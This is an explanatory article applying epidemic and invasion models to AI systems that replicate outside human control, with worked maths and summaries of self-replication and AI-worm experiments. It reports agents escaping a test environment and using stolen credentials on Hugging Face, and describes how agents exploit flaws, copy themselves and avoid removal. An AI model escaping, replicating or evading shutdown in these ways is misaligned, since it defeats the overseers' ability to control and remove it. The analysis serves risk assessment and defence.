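# Epidemic and invasion models of how an uncontrolled AI spreads or dies out

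## What it means for an uncontrolled AI to spread or die out

Epidemic models describe how an infection grows or fades in a population. Invasion models do the same for plants and animals that arrive somewhere new. Both compare additions with losses, and in 2026 several researchers applied this comparison to AI systems running outside human control. Such a system might start more copies of itself on other machines, and people might find those copies and shut them down. Whether the AI vanishes, survives in a few places or spreads widely depends largely on how fast it makes copies compared with how fast people shut them down.

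In July 2026, AI models belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped a closed testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that a swarm of AI agents able to take over the internet might be only six to twelve months away. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports both his warning and the replies of skeptics. One skeptic, the Columbia University computing professor Vishal Misra, said that the agents had done what their training rewarded and that the security around them was "extremely lax". An epidemic model can break this disagreement into measurable rates, though it cannot settle who is right.

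### Uncontrolled AIs, units and hosts

Researchers have not agreed on what "loss of control" means. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares definitions from several bodies and finds that they differ too much to produce a common one. Some are based on control, others on oversight, and some require catastrophic consequences. More recently, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes loss of control as scenarios in which advanced AI systems "operate outside of human control, with no clear path to regaining control".

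That last clause makes it awkward to ask whether an AI dies out, because it puts part of the answer into the definition. An agent that an administrator finds and deletes after two days would arguably never have been out of control. A looser definition works better for models of spread. An uncontrolled AI is a running AI system that nobody responsible for it currently directs or can stop by ordinary means, whether or not somebody manages to stop it later. It may have escaped, or a person may have released it on purpose. The definition leaves out what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop making decisions themselves. That may be a serious problem, but it gives a model of spread nothing to count.

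Files, machines, processes and accounts can all multiply at different speeds, so a model of spread has to specify what it counts. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) counts active AI systems. A system joins the population in this model only if it is running and can contribute to later attempts to add members. Copying a model's weights (the large file of numbers that makes up a trained model), renting a server or restarting a crashed agent adds to the count only if it produces another working system. A controller program and its subagents count once if they act as one system.

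For uncontrolled AI, a unit is one active AI system outside human control that can help set up more such systems. A host is a machine, rented server or account on which a unit can run. Suppose a unit uploads its weights to ten servers and gets the model running on two of them, but on one of those two the model has no tools and can't do anything further. There are now eleven copies of the weights and three running systems, but only two of those systems are units.

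The reason for the strictness is that a chain of replication continues only if the new system can repeat what the old one did. Crawley and Tanaka note that models of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) similarly distinguish a compromised machine from one that has joined the network. They are less strict about how a new unit arises. It might run on a stolen account with an AI company, or on hijacked hardware with a model that anyone can download. It might also be an existing AI system that the others have recruited. It does not have to be an exact copy. A unit is lost when it runs out of computing budget, loses access to its host, or meets a defender who notices it.

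### Weights, text files and behavior

Most writing on AI replication has in mind a system that takes its weights along. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication this way: the agent deploys a complete working replica, with weights, application code and runtime environment, on other machines without human supervision. The older and broader notion is autonomous replication and adaptation, which Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, set out in 2023. On their definition an AI system has this capability to the extent that it can, by itself, do all of the following:

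- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its own weights and supporting software on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognize that a strategy is failing and switch to another.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escaping from the developer off the list because they wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk if somebody leaked or stole the weights. The choice also suits an epidemic model, since how the first unit gets out is separate from how fast units multiply afterwards. But the definition doesn't cover removal, so an AI could meet all four criteria and still lose units faster than it gained them.

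A copy of an AI that includes its own weights is hard to recall. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes a replicating agent that has left its original infrastructure as having "no single off switch". But the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up about a terabyte. Uploading them would take more than nine days over a slow home connection of ten megabits per second, or a little over two hours over a gigabit line. The receiving host also needs hardware that can run the model.

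Some agents can spread by copying far less data. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that became popular in early 2026, stores what distinguishes each agent in a few text files of about 50 kilobytes and relies on a model running on someone else's computers. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a post from the same period, describes how such an agent could spread. In its deliberately harmless example, a user tells her agent to copy itself to a cloud provider. While she sleeps, the agent uses her credentials to create a virtual server, installs the freely available program, uploads its text files in about a second and starts the new instance. The copying would become a problem if nobody were monitoring the second instance and it went on to make a third.

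A text-file agent has little to copy when it spreads, but it depends on outside services. It needs a server and access to a model, and over time it probably needs income to pay for both. The cloud provider can close the server, the company running the model can refuse the requests, and a payment firm can cut off the money. According to the post, these measures can fail because an agent can switch to another model, including an open one. The post rates this threat as milder than escaped weights and likely to arrive sooner, with computer viruses as the closest comparison. That seems a fair reading of the trade-off, though it rests on general reasoning about costs and not on measurements of agents in the wild.

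Unsafe behavior can also spread between agents that never move. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an epidemic with a seed, contagion and recovery. An agent doing ordinary work finds a forbidden shortcut and leaves a description where other agents can read it. Some of them adopt the shortcut and pass it along, while others reject it or stop partway. No weights change and no new system starts. In the Hugging Face incident, agents shared discoveries on an unauthorized message board. The paper cites an outside investigation's figures of roughly 1,200 participants and more than 70,000 messages and files, with about 700 agents taking part in the attack. It cautions that the agents' convergence on one board does not show how they found it. Common instructions or independent discovery could explain the convergence as well as contagion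 could.

When behavior spreads, the agents already running are the hosts, and the number to track is how many of them are affected. An affected agent is not a unit if its operator can still switch it off. But an agent that takes up a shared plan and then helps set up systems beyond any operator's reach counts as both an affected agent and a unit.

### Compartment models and the reproduction number

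Epidemiologists usually begin by sorting a population into compartments, which in the SIR model are susceptible, infected and removed. New infections appear in proportion to the number of susceptible individuals multiplied by the number of infected ones, and infected individuals are removed at a steady rate, when they recover with immunity or die. Removed individuals never become susceptible again, so the number of susceptible individuals falls and the outbreak eventually ends, often before everyone has been infected. In the SIS model, infected individuals become susceptible again when they recover, so an infection can circulate indefinitely at a level where new cases balance recoveries. According to *Mathematical epidemiology is not an oxymoron*, viral diseases such as measles generally produce immunity, as in the SIR model, while bacterial ones such as gonorrhea do not, as in the SIS model.

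Whether a computer can be reinfected depends on what the defender does after finding an intruder. If the defender deletes the software and closes the hole it came through, the machine can't be infected again, as in the SIR model. But if the defender deletes the software and leaves a stolen password unchanged, the machine becomes susceptible again, as in the SIS model. *Networking* (2011) gives reinfection as the reason the SIS model can represent computer viruses, and *AgentWorm* (2026) uses the same model for AI agents that their operators periodically clean up. Real populations of hosts presumably include both kinds of machine.

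Both models have a tipping point where the reproduction number, R, equals 1. For an uncontrolled AI, R is the average number of new units that one unit sets up before its removal. An agent that sets up one new unit every ten days and runs for an average of twenty days before somebody shuts it down has an R of 2. If defenders cut its average lifetime to five days, R falls to 0.5, even though the agent is just as capable. Because R depends on the AI's surroundings as well as the AI itself, a laboratory test of the AI alone cannot measure it.

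*Etymologia* (Sharma, Sharma and Singh, 2023) traces the reproduction number to demography, where it described how fast a human population replaces itself, and dates its modern use in epidemiology to George Macdonald's malaria models of 1952. Ronald Ross had earlier proposed a threshold, a critical level for malaria. W. O. Kermack and A. G. McKendrick, whose papers date from 1927 on (*Mathematical modeling in perspective of vector-borne viral infections*), gave the SIR model its standard form. *How mathematical epidemiology became a field of biology* recounts that they generalized Ross's idea into a critical number of susceptible people below which an infection cannot establish itself.

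In the early 1990s, Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied epidemic models to computer viruses. According to *Adaptive Epidemic Dynamics in Networks* (2013), their early work kept the simplifying assumption of a homogeneous population, in which any machine can infect any other with equal ease. Only a small fraction of known viruses ever appeared in real incidents, which *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes partly to many viruses being below the epidemic threshold. Later work, such as *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, applied the SIR model to computer worms, and *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) defines R for AI agents that infect one another.

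### The threshold argument

The simplest way to apply all this to AI is to say that an uncontrolled AI with R above 1 spreads beyond its place of origin, and one with R below 1 dies out. Set out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. On average, each unit sets up more than one other unit before its removal.
2. This stays true outside the place where people lost control of the AI.
3. The average does not depend on how many units there are.
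4. It holds long enough for the population to establish itself.

Therefore the AI spreads. If premise 1 is false, the AI dies out.

Premise 1 alone does not ensure that an AI spreads, because it describes an average and a small population can die out by chance. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, describe a virus in terms of a birth rate, the daily chance that an infected machine infects another, and a death rate, the daily chance that somebody finds and cleans it. They write that a virus whose birth rate exceeds its death rate has a chance to spread but may still die out before it gets far. An AI can die out in the same way if its only unit loses its server on the second day. Premise 4 is needed because a population takes time to grow out of this fragile stage, and the chance that it never does can be calculated from R and a few other quantities. Spreading also gets harder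 over time because defenders learn and the easiest hosts are taken first.

Premise 2 is a real assumption because the place where people lose control of an AI is probably unusual. A developer's own data center has powerful hardware and perhaps the weights within reach, but it also has the staff most likely to notice something odd. R could therefore rise or fall once the AI gets out. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that an AI running on outside hardware would have "no one to turn you off", and that it could go on to hack more machines or find money. In effect, he is claiming that removal is slower outside. Misra's complaint about lax security concerns the other half of the ratio, since success against a badly guarded test environment is little evidence of how often the same agents would succeed against better-defended hosts. Neither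 remark is a measurement. Place did matter for ordinary computer viruses, at least. White and colleagues found that anti-virus software was remarkably effective inside particular organizations but did not cause the major shifts in how common viruses were worldwide.

Premise 3 is easiest to see in Crawley and Tanaka's simplest model, where every unit works alone. The expected population grows if the chance that an attempt to add units succeeds, multiplied by the average number of units a success adds, is greater than the share of units lost in the time an attempt takes. If a success adds two units and a fifth of all units disappear in each round, the break-even success rate is one in ten. This condition doesn't depend on population size, so five units and five thousand are expected to grow or shrink by the same percentage.

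If units pool their work and larger groups succeed more often, a population can shrink while it is small and grow once it is large, even if no single unit becomes more capable. A test on a few units could then accurately measure R as well below 1, but the conclusion that the AI dies out would still be wrong for a bigger group.

The negative half has another gap. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) proves that even if every line of unauthorized copies is certain to end, the expected total number of copies can grow without limit as long as an expanding source keeps starting new lines.

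### Extinction, bounded persistence and wide spread

An uncontrolled AI can go extinct, persist within bounds, or spread widely. Extinction means that no units are still running. Stored weights or text files may remain, so an extinct AI can start again if a person or another AI launches a copy. Bounded persistence means that units keep running in limited numbers or in a limited set of hosts, with replacements roughly matching removals. Wide spread means that units are running across many organizations at once, so removing them from any one organization hardly affects the total.

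All of these outcomes are possible when R starts above 1. Extinction is less likely, but whether growth stops at fifty units or fifty million depends on how many hosts there are and how R changes as the AI takes them over. Outcomes for early computer viruses were mostly modest. White and colleagues followed several hundred thousand office PCs for six years and saw fewer than a tenth of the thousands of known viruses in actual incidents. The viruses that succeeded took months or years to become widespread, and even the most common affected only a small percentage of all computers. These viruses mostly traveled on floppy disks that people carried between machines, so their slowness is weak evidence about software that can look for its own hosts.

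Their data also show that a small surviving population can be hard to tell from none. The Brain virus, one of the first to infect PCs, turned up several times in the monitored machines between mid-1988 and mid-1990. It then seemed to be gone until it appeared once more in early 1992.

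## The reproduction number and the chance that an outbreak dies out

A population of units can die out by chance even when R is above 1, and the Galton-Watson branching process can be used to calculate the probability. In this model, each individual independently produces a random number of successors, and the same probabilities apply to everyone in every generation. The model grew out of a Victorian worry that aristocratic surnames were disappearing. Francis Galton wanted to know how often a surname would vanish simply because its holders happened to have no sons. According to *Mathematical epidemiology*, the original proof had a gap that Steffensen closed much later, and epidemiologists took up the result later still. They needed it because the SIR model assumes large compartments and smooth averages, so it describes an outbreak with one or two cases poorly.

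### Generating functions and the threshold at R = 1

The calculation starts from a list of probabilities: p₀ is the chance that a unit sets up no other units before its removal, p₁ the chance that it sets up exactly one, and so on. This list is the offspring distribution, and its average is R. A generating function turns the list into a single formula:

G(s) = p₀ + p₁s + p₂s² + p₃s³ + …

Let q be the extinction probability, the chance that a line starting from one unit eventually ends. If the first unit sets up no others, the line ends with it. If it sets up two, both of their lines have to end, which happens with probability q² because the two are independent. If it sets up three, the probability is q³. Weighting each case by its probability and adding the results gives G(q), so q must satisfy q = G(q).

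Suppose a unit has a 25% chance of setting up no others, a 25% chance of setting up one and a 50% chance of setting up two. R is then 1.25, and the equation q = 0.25 + 0.25q + 0.5q² has two solutions, 0.5 and 1. Because the probabilities add up to 1, q = 1 is a solution for every offspring distribution. Finding the chance that the outbreak dies out therefore requires a rule for choosing between the solutions.

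Following the line one generation at a time shows which solution is the extinction probability. The chance that the line has ended after one generation is G(0), or 0.25. Putting 0.25 back into G gives the chance that it has ended after two generations, 0.34, and repeating the step gives 0.40 after three. These chances keep rising toward 0.5 but can't pass it, because G increases with s and G(0.5) is 0.5. The extinction probability is therefore always the smallest non-negative solution of G(s) = s, which is how *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens* defines it for a disease outbreak.

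A graph of G shows why the threshold is R = 1. The curve bends upward and reaches height 1 at s = 1, where its slope is R, as *Sensitivity analysis of epidemic forecasting and spreading on networks* (2025) explains. Solutions of q = G(q) are the points where the curve meets the diagonal. If R is 1 or less, the curve stays above the diagonal until s = 1, so the only solution is 1 and extinction is certain. If R is above 1, the curve lies below the diagonal just before s = 1. It starts at height p₀, on or above the diagonal, so it must also meet the diagonal at some q below 1. *Reproduction numbers for epidemic models with households and other social structures* sets aside one trivial exception, in which every individual has exactly one successor and the line never ends.

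### Constant rates and a worked example

Generations are hard to observe, and defenders are more likely to know how many new units appear per day. Let λ be the replication rate, the average number of new working units that one unit sets up per day, and μ the removal rate, the chance per day that a unit is lost. A unit then lasts 1/μ days on average, so R = λ/μ. *Stochastic Modeling of an Infectious Disease, Part I* (Kobayashi, 2020) traces this model to William Feller's 1939 work on population growth. *On the Generalized "Birth-and-Death" Process* (Kendall, 1948) lets the rates change over time, for example with the seasons.

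With constant rates, a unit replicates before it is removed with probability λ/(λ + μ). Replication leaves two units, and both lines must die out for the outbreak to end. The extinction probability from one founder, q, therefore satisfies q = μ/(λ + μ) + q² × λ/(λ + μ), which has solutions 1 and μ/λ. When R is above 1, q is μ/λ, or 1/R, and the extinction probability from n independent founders is (μ/λ)ⁿ. Allen's *Continuous-Time Birth and Death Processes* gives the expected number of units after t days as n multiplied by e^((λ−μ)t), which doubles every ln 2/(λ − μ) days.

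If each unit of an AI makes a working copy every four days on average and lasts five days on average, then λ = 0.25, μ = 0.2 and R = 1.25. The doubling time is 0.693/0.05, or about 14 days. Although this AI can grow exponentially, it would die out with probability 0.8 if it started from one unit and 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, if it started from ten.

Most of the lines that disappear do so quickly. *Population models at stochastic times* (2014) gives a formula for the chance that a line has ended by a given day, and the worked example yields these figures for a single founder:

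| Day | Chance that the line has ended | Expected number of units | Average number in lines still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47% | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 14 | 67% | 2.0 | 6 |
| 30 | 76% | 4.5 | 18 |
| 60 | 79% | 20 | 96 |

On day 60 the expected number of units is 20, but nearly four in five lines have none and the others average almost a hundred. A line that survives to day 60 has only about a 4% chance of ever dying out, compared with 80% when it started.

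If the replication rate falls to 0.16 a day, R is 0.8 and extinction is certain, but not immediate. The founder sets up 0.8 units on average, those set up 0.64, and so on, so the average total, including the founder, is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 units. Few lines are close to this average, because about 56% of founders set up nothing and a small number of long chains pull the average up. The chance that such a line ever has ten units running at once is about 3%, against 22% when R is 1.25. Finding ten units is therefore evidence that R is above 1, but it isn't conclusive, particularly if many lines have started and only the largest attracted attention.

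### Why the mean is not enough

The three-outcome example and the constant-rate example both had an R of 1.25, but their extinction probabilities were 0.5 and 0.8 because their offspring distributions differ in spread. With a constant removal rate, some units last a few hours and others several weeks, so the number of successors varies widely. If every unit instead ran on a server lease of exactly five days and nothing else removed it, R and the average lifetime would stay the same, but the number of successors would follow a Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur in a fixed time when they happen at random at a steady rate. The extinction probability from one founder would fall from 0.8 to 0.63, and the doubling time would fall from 14 days to about seven and a half, because all of a unit's copies would appear within its first five days.

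Breban and Schneider (2024), in *Emergence failure of early epidemics*, point out the same discrepancy between Kendall's 1/R and the Poisson answer. They attribute it to counting extinction in time instead of in generations. That can't fully explain the discrepancy, because a line with no members left is extinct either way. The discrepancy comes from how much lifetimes vary.

Variation between units can be much larger than this. In 2005 James Lloyd-Smith and colleagues, studying superspreading of human diseases, described it with a negative binomial distribution, which has an average R and a dispersion k. Its generating function is G(s) = (1 + (R/k)(1 − s))^(−k). A large k means that individuals are much alike, with the Poisson distribution as the limit, and a k near 0 means that a few individuals cause most of the spread. The constant-rate model corresponds to k = 1. For R = 2, solving q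 = G(q) gives:

| Offspring distribution | Units that set up no others | Extinction from one founder | Extinction from ten founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 14% | 0.20 | below 0.001 |
| k = 1 | 33% | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| k = 0.1 | 74% | 0.89 | 0.31 |

A k of 0.1 is plausible. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* fitted a branching process to the number of imported and local cases in each country early in the pandemic. With R at 2.5, it estimated k at 0.1, with a plausible range of 0.05 to 0.2, so roughly 10% of infected people might have caused 80% of further infections. At those values, an outbreak started by a single imported case would have died out about 86% of the time, but the disease still caused a pandemic.

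The spread of uncontrolled AIs could plausibly be this uneven. Most units might land on a host with nothing useful nearby, while one finds a password that opens hundreds of servers. Most escapes would then die out, so a record of harmless escapes would be weak evidence that R is below 1. Researchers have so far measured dispersion among agents only for behavior passed between agents that are already running.

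### A cap on contacts

Worms, programs that spread from machine to machine without human help, are some of the closest precedents in computing. Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005), in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, used a Galton-Watson process to work out how to keep a worm's R below 1 without detecting the worm.

In this model, an infected machine contacts internet addresses at random. If a fraction p of all addresses belongs to vulnerable machines, and each infected machine can make at most M contacts before somebody checks and cleans it, it infects M × p others on average. The outbreak is therefore certain to die out exactly when M is no larger than 1/p. The Code Red worm of 2001 had about 360,000 vulnerable machines among some 4.3 billion possible addresses, so p was about one in 11,930. A cap of 11,930 contacts per machine would have guaranteed that the worm died out. For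 the Slammer worm, with about 120,000 vulnerable machines, the cap would have been 35,791.

The total number of contacts matters here, not their speed. At six contacts a second, the speed Sellke and colleagues used in their simulations, a machine reaches a cap of 10,000 in under half an hour. A stealthy worm might take weeks to reach the cap, but it makes no more contacts from each machine. By contrast, a speed limit of one contact a second does not restrict a worm that stays below that rate.

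An outbreak that is certain to die out could still infect many machines first, so the researchers also calculated the total number infected. With ten machines infected at the start and a cap of 10,000, M × p is 0.83 and the average total is about 58. The total stays below 360 with probability 0.99. A tighter cap of 5,000 keeps it to 27 or fewer with probability 0.95. A thousand simulated outbreaks with the cap at 10,000 closely matched the predicted distribution, though individual runs varied widely, with one infecting about 300 machines and another 55. Ordinary users would hardly notice such caps. In a month of traffic from 1,645 machines at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, 97% of the machines contacted fewer than 100 different addresses, and the busiest contacted about 4,000.

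The result carries over to AI in a weaker form. R is the number of attempts a unit makes in its lifetime multiplied by the average number of new units per attempt, so a cap on attempts limits R however fast the unit works. But Code Red needed thousands of attempts to infect a new host because it chose addresses at random. An AI that picks its targets might succeed once in twenty attempts, and the cap would then have to be twenty, which would interfere with legitimate work. Attempts also have to be counted outside the host, because a unit with full control of a machine could reset a counter kept there. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (2008), the journal version, extends the model to worms that favor certain addresses, but these are still very different from an attacker that reads and plans.

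### Repeated escapes

If an AI has an R of 0.8, the line of copies from each escape eventually dies out, but the AI can persist indefinitely if escapes keep happening. Mathematicians treat new escapes as immigration. According to *On the balance between Emigration and Immigration as Random Walks* (2023), immigration keeps a subcritical population (one with R below 1) from going extinct, and the population generally settles into a steady pattern of random ups and downs.

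If the rates are constant and ν new escapes occur per day, the long-run average number of units is ν/(μ − λ). *A multispecies birth-death-immigration process and its diffusion approximation* (2014) also gives the share of time with no units, (1 − λ/μ)^(ν/λ). With λ = 0.16 and μ = 0.2, one escape a month keeps an average of 0.8 units running, and at least one is running about 28% of the time. With one escape a week, the average is 3.6 units, and at least one is running 76% of the time. With one a day, the average is 25 units, and at least one is almost always running.

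Cadotte separates the contribution of the source from that of the lines it starts. If an unauthorized copy leaves b successors on average, each new arrival adds 1/(1 − b) to the expected total, which for b = 0.8 is again five. The expected total over all time is finite only if the total number of arrivals is finite. If the number of arrivals per generation falls only in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the population at any time shrinks toward zero, but the running total still grows without limit, though very slowly.

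Repeated escapes with R at 0.8 could look much like a self-sustaining population that has run out of hosts. Closing the source of the escapes would end the outbreak in the first case, because the remaining lines would die out by themselves, but a self-sustaining population would persist. Defenders could tell the two apart by tracing where new units come from. Repeated escapes also give a variant with R above 1, if one appears among them, more chances to take hold.

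When R is above 1, growth is unpredictable even with a steady inflow of new cases. Kobayashi simulated an epidemic with λ = 0.3, μ = 0.1 and one new case arriving from outside every five days on average. Twelve runs with identical settings differed widely, and more of them fell below the curve for the expected number of cases than above it. A few very large runs pull the mean up, so a forecast based on the mean will usually be too high.

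### Testing the threshold argument

Even if all four premises of the threshold argument are true, an AI with R above 1 is not certain to spread, as the argument concludes. Under the branching process, n founders start a lasting population with probability 1 − qⁿ, which in the worked example is 20% for one founder and 89% for ten. The argument's conclusion about R at or below 1 is better supported, because every separate line does then end, even if new escapes keep the AI present.

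A population that lasts may still be small. The basic branching process assumes unlimited hosts, so a line that survives grows forever. Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2020), in *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control*, ran a random version of the SIR model with 1,000 people and R = 2. Virtually every outbreak infected either 1 to 20 people or 700 to 860. The branching calculation gives the share of outbreaks in the upper group but not how many people those outbreaks infect.

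If a population's size is limited, it must eventually die out by chance even after it gets established, but the wait can be extremely long. In one of Allen's examples, where individuals multiply at up to one a day and growth levels off at five individuals, extinction takes less than a year on average. If growth levels off at ten, it takes more than 300 years. Defenders can therefore count on chance alone to remove a very small surviving group, but not one even slightly larger.

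All of these probabilities assume independence, meaning that chains of infection started by different individuals do not affect one another. Thompson and colleagues state this as an assumption of the standard formula. People who catch a virus differ in health and habits, but copies of an AI share the same weights, so if one copy fails at a task, the others often will too.

Extra founders offer much less protection against a common cause of failure than the formula (μ/λ)ⁿ gives. Suppose nobody knows whether a new model can manage some necessary step of replication. R is 2 if it can and 0.5 if it can't, and the two cases are equally likely, so the average R is 1.25, as in the worked example. The extinction probability from one founder is 0.75, close to the earlier 0.8. From ten founders it is still 0.50 instead of 0.11, because there is an even chance that none of the ten can manage the step.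 Shared removal has a similar effect. If all ten run through one stolen account and there is a 30% chance that the provider closes it on the first day, the extinction probability rises from 0.11 to at least 0.37.

Conditions can also change for all units at once, for instance when a software company fixes a security flaw that they all exploit. Smith and Wilkinson introduced branching processes in a random environment to model this, according to *Branching processes in correlated random environment* (2019). The threshold then depends on the average of log R rather than the average of R. *Catastrophe-dispersion models in random and varying environments across generations* (2026) applies this rule to colonies that suffer shared catastrophes. Extinction is certain if the average of log R is negative.

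An AI can have an average R above 1 and still be certain to go extinct. Suppose R is 2 in some generations and 0.4 in others, at random and equally often. The average is 1.2, so premise 1 seems to hold, but one generation of each kind together multiply the population by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and every line eventually dies out. The expected number of units still grows by 20% per generation because a few rare lines have long runs of generations in which R is 2.

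*Noise can lead to exponential epidemic spreading despite R0 below one* (Pausch, Garcia-Millan and Pruessner, 2021) shows that when the removal rate fluctuates for the whole population at once, the expected number of cases can grow even if R, calculated without the fluctuations, is below 1. Populations tend to be large when removal has been weak for a while, so more individuals experience weak removal than strong. This result concerns the expected number of cases, which the simulations averaged over ten million runs. In the paper's first model, where the removal rate drifts around a fixed mean, the logarithm rule implies that every line still ends if R is below 1. For defenders, the finding means that long lapses in removal can produce rare, large outbreaks, but not that a typical subcritical AI will persist.

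Agents can also depend on one another directly, as those in the Hugging Face incident did when they pooled their discoveries. Once one agent tells the others about a way in, their attempts are no longer independent. A discovery by any agent could raise λ for all of them, so two populations that start with the same R could soon have very different values of R. If larger groups also make such discoveries more often, as Crawley and Tanaka assume for units that collaborate, ten founders together may succeed where ten separate attempts with one founder each would all have failed.

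## Replication rate, or how fast one running AI sets up another

Calculating R for a real AI requires its replication rate, λ, which nobody has measured outside a laboratory. Experiments have measured parts of it, and one ran long enough to give a rough estimate of λ.

### Attempts, successes and working units

The replication rate is the product of three quantities:

λ = a × p × m

Here a is the number of attempts a unit makes per day to set up others, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and m is the average number of working units that a success adds. A unit that makes two attempts a day, succeeds once in ten tries and adds an average of 1.25 units per success has a λ of 0.25, as in the earlier worked example.

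Doubling any of these quantities doubles λ. The number of attempts depends mostly on how fast the model runs and how long it spends on each target. The chance of success depends on the model's skill and on how secure the hosts are. The gain per success is 1 if each success yields a single machine, and higher if it yields an account that can start many servers. It falls below 1 if some of the new copies don't work.

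Attempts also depend on whether the AI tries to spread at all. An AI that never tries has a λ of zero, however skilled it is. In the worm and hacking experiments below, researchers instructed their agents to spread. The technology news site The Decoder points out that one of these experiments tests the ability to self-replicate, not the propensity.

Because an attempt usually takes many steps in a row, p can change abruptly. If an attempt takes ten steps and any failure ruins it, a model that gets each step right 75% of the time completes only 6% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 82%. Real agents can go back and retry a step, so this calculation underestimates their success rate, but it shows how a model can seem competent at each part of replication and still almost never complete the whole process.

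In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute tested seven leading models on RepliBench, a set of tests it built for the component skills of replication. None of the models had all of the skills. They were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access. The institute did not claim that a model able to pass every test could replicate from end to end.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested complete replications, and 11 of their 32 AI systems copied themselves. This result counts systems, not attempts, so it doesn't give p for any one system. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) also points out that replication benchmarks of this kind do not test whether an AI can spread by taking over other machines on a varied network. RepliBench and the Fudan test both measured skills that contribute to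 p. Neither measured how many attempts a unit would make in a day or how long its copies would survive, so R can't be calculated from either.

### Copies that can make copies

RepliBench's recursive replication task tested whether an agent's copy could repeat the task. If copies are worse at it than the original, counting only the first generation can overstate the spread. Suppose a very capable AI sets up five copies of a weaker model before somebody shuts it down, and each copy sets up 0.3 more on average. R is 5 for the first AI but only 0.3 for its copies, so the line is subcritical after the first generation and dies out after about seven copies in all, 5/(1 − 0.3).

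*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports Palisade Research's May 2026 tests of how often an agent could take over a vulnerable machine and start a working replica there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. Neither model had access to its own weights, so instead of copying itself, each installed Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba whose weights anyone can download. When Qwen models carried out the attack and copied their own weights, Qwen3.6-27B, with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 33% of attempts and the much larger Qwen3.5-122B in only 6% to 19%.

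The 81% therefore applies to only one generation. The replicas that Opus leaves behind are Qwen models, so any further spread happens at Qwen's success rate, which was at most 33% in these tests. According to Palisade, a successful replica can repeat the process against a new target. A closed model could keep its own success rate in later generations only if every new unit could reach the company's servers, and the company can cut off that access.

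The Decoder reports that a successful hop from one machine to the next takes about 50 minutes. If a unit could start a new attempt every 50 minutes and always had a fresh target, a success rate of 33% would give a λ of more than nine units a day. That is a ceiling for this setup, not a forecast. Palisade had made the targets vulnerable on purpose, and the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly, in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much weaker results in a monitored company network. Palisade also published a simulator that extrapolates the spread by assuming that agents would do just as well in the real world, which O'Reilly doubts.

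Palisade's experiment measured p and how long a successful replication took, both under favorable conditions. It did not measure how long an agent would need to find such targets elsewhere. Nobody was looking for the replicas, so the experiment also provides no estimate of the removal rate or R.

The rise in success rates is harder to dismiss than the rates themselves. The Decoder puts the success rate of Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, at around 5%, and Anthropic's models reached 81% on these tasks within a year. In the ten-step example, improving the success rate of each step from 75% to 98% would produce the whole rise. If real attempts work anything like that, a model that almost always fails today may need only a modest improvement to usually succeed.

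### A week on 33 machines

Guan and colleagues, a team led from the University of Toronto, ran an AI worm long enough to observe several generations. They built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices, and planted at least one security flaw in each machine. In each of 15 runs, they released a single agent and left it alone for seven days. The agent used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-center graphics card.

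On average, the worm gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and got working copies of itself running on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. Those copies made further copies. The longest chain in a run averaged 5.1 generations, and two runs reached a seventh generation. This is much better evidence of self-sustaining spread than a single successful copy, because agents in later generations had to repeat what the first agent had done.

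Guan and colleagues also recorded where attempts failed. The agents correctly identified the flaw in 82% of attempts and gained administrator access in 44%. Once they had access, they started a working copy 88% of the time. Most failures to gain access came from mistakes in code the model had written rather than a bad choice of approach. One agent's failure was rarely final, because other copies tried the same machine again.

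Patching known flaws might not have reduced p to zero. Three of the machines had flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. Working from published descriptions, the agents succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on these machines. An older worm with a fixed list of flaws could not have exploited any that were not on its list.

The count of 20.4 includes copies that could not run the model themselves and worked only as long as another machine answered their requests. In the main runs, every copy sent its requests to a shared pool of graphics cards that the researchers provided, although the design calls for copies on powerful machines to run the model for copies on weak ones.

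In a separate test, Guan and colleagues gave the agent full access to machines with graphics cards and asked it to install the model as well as the worm. It succeeded in 68.8% of 32 attempts, compared with 93.8% for starting a copy that used a model running elsewhere. Counting only copies with their own model would lower m by about a quarter on such machines.

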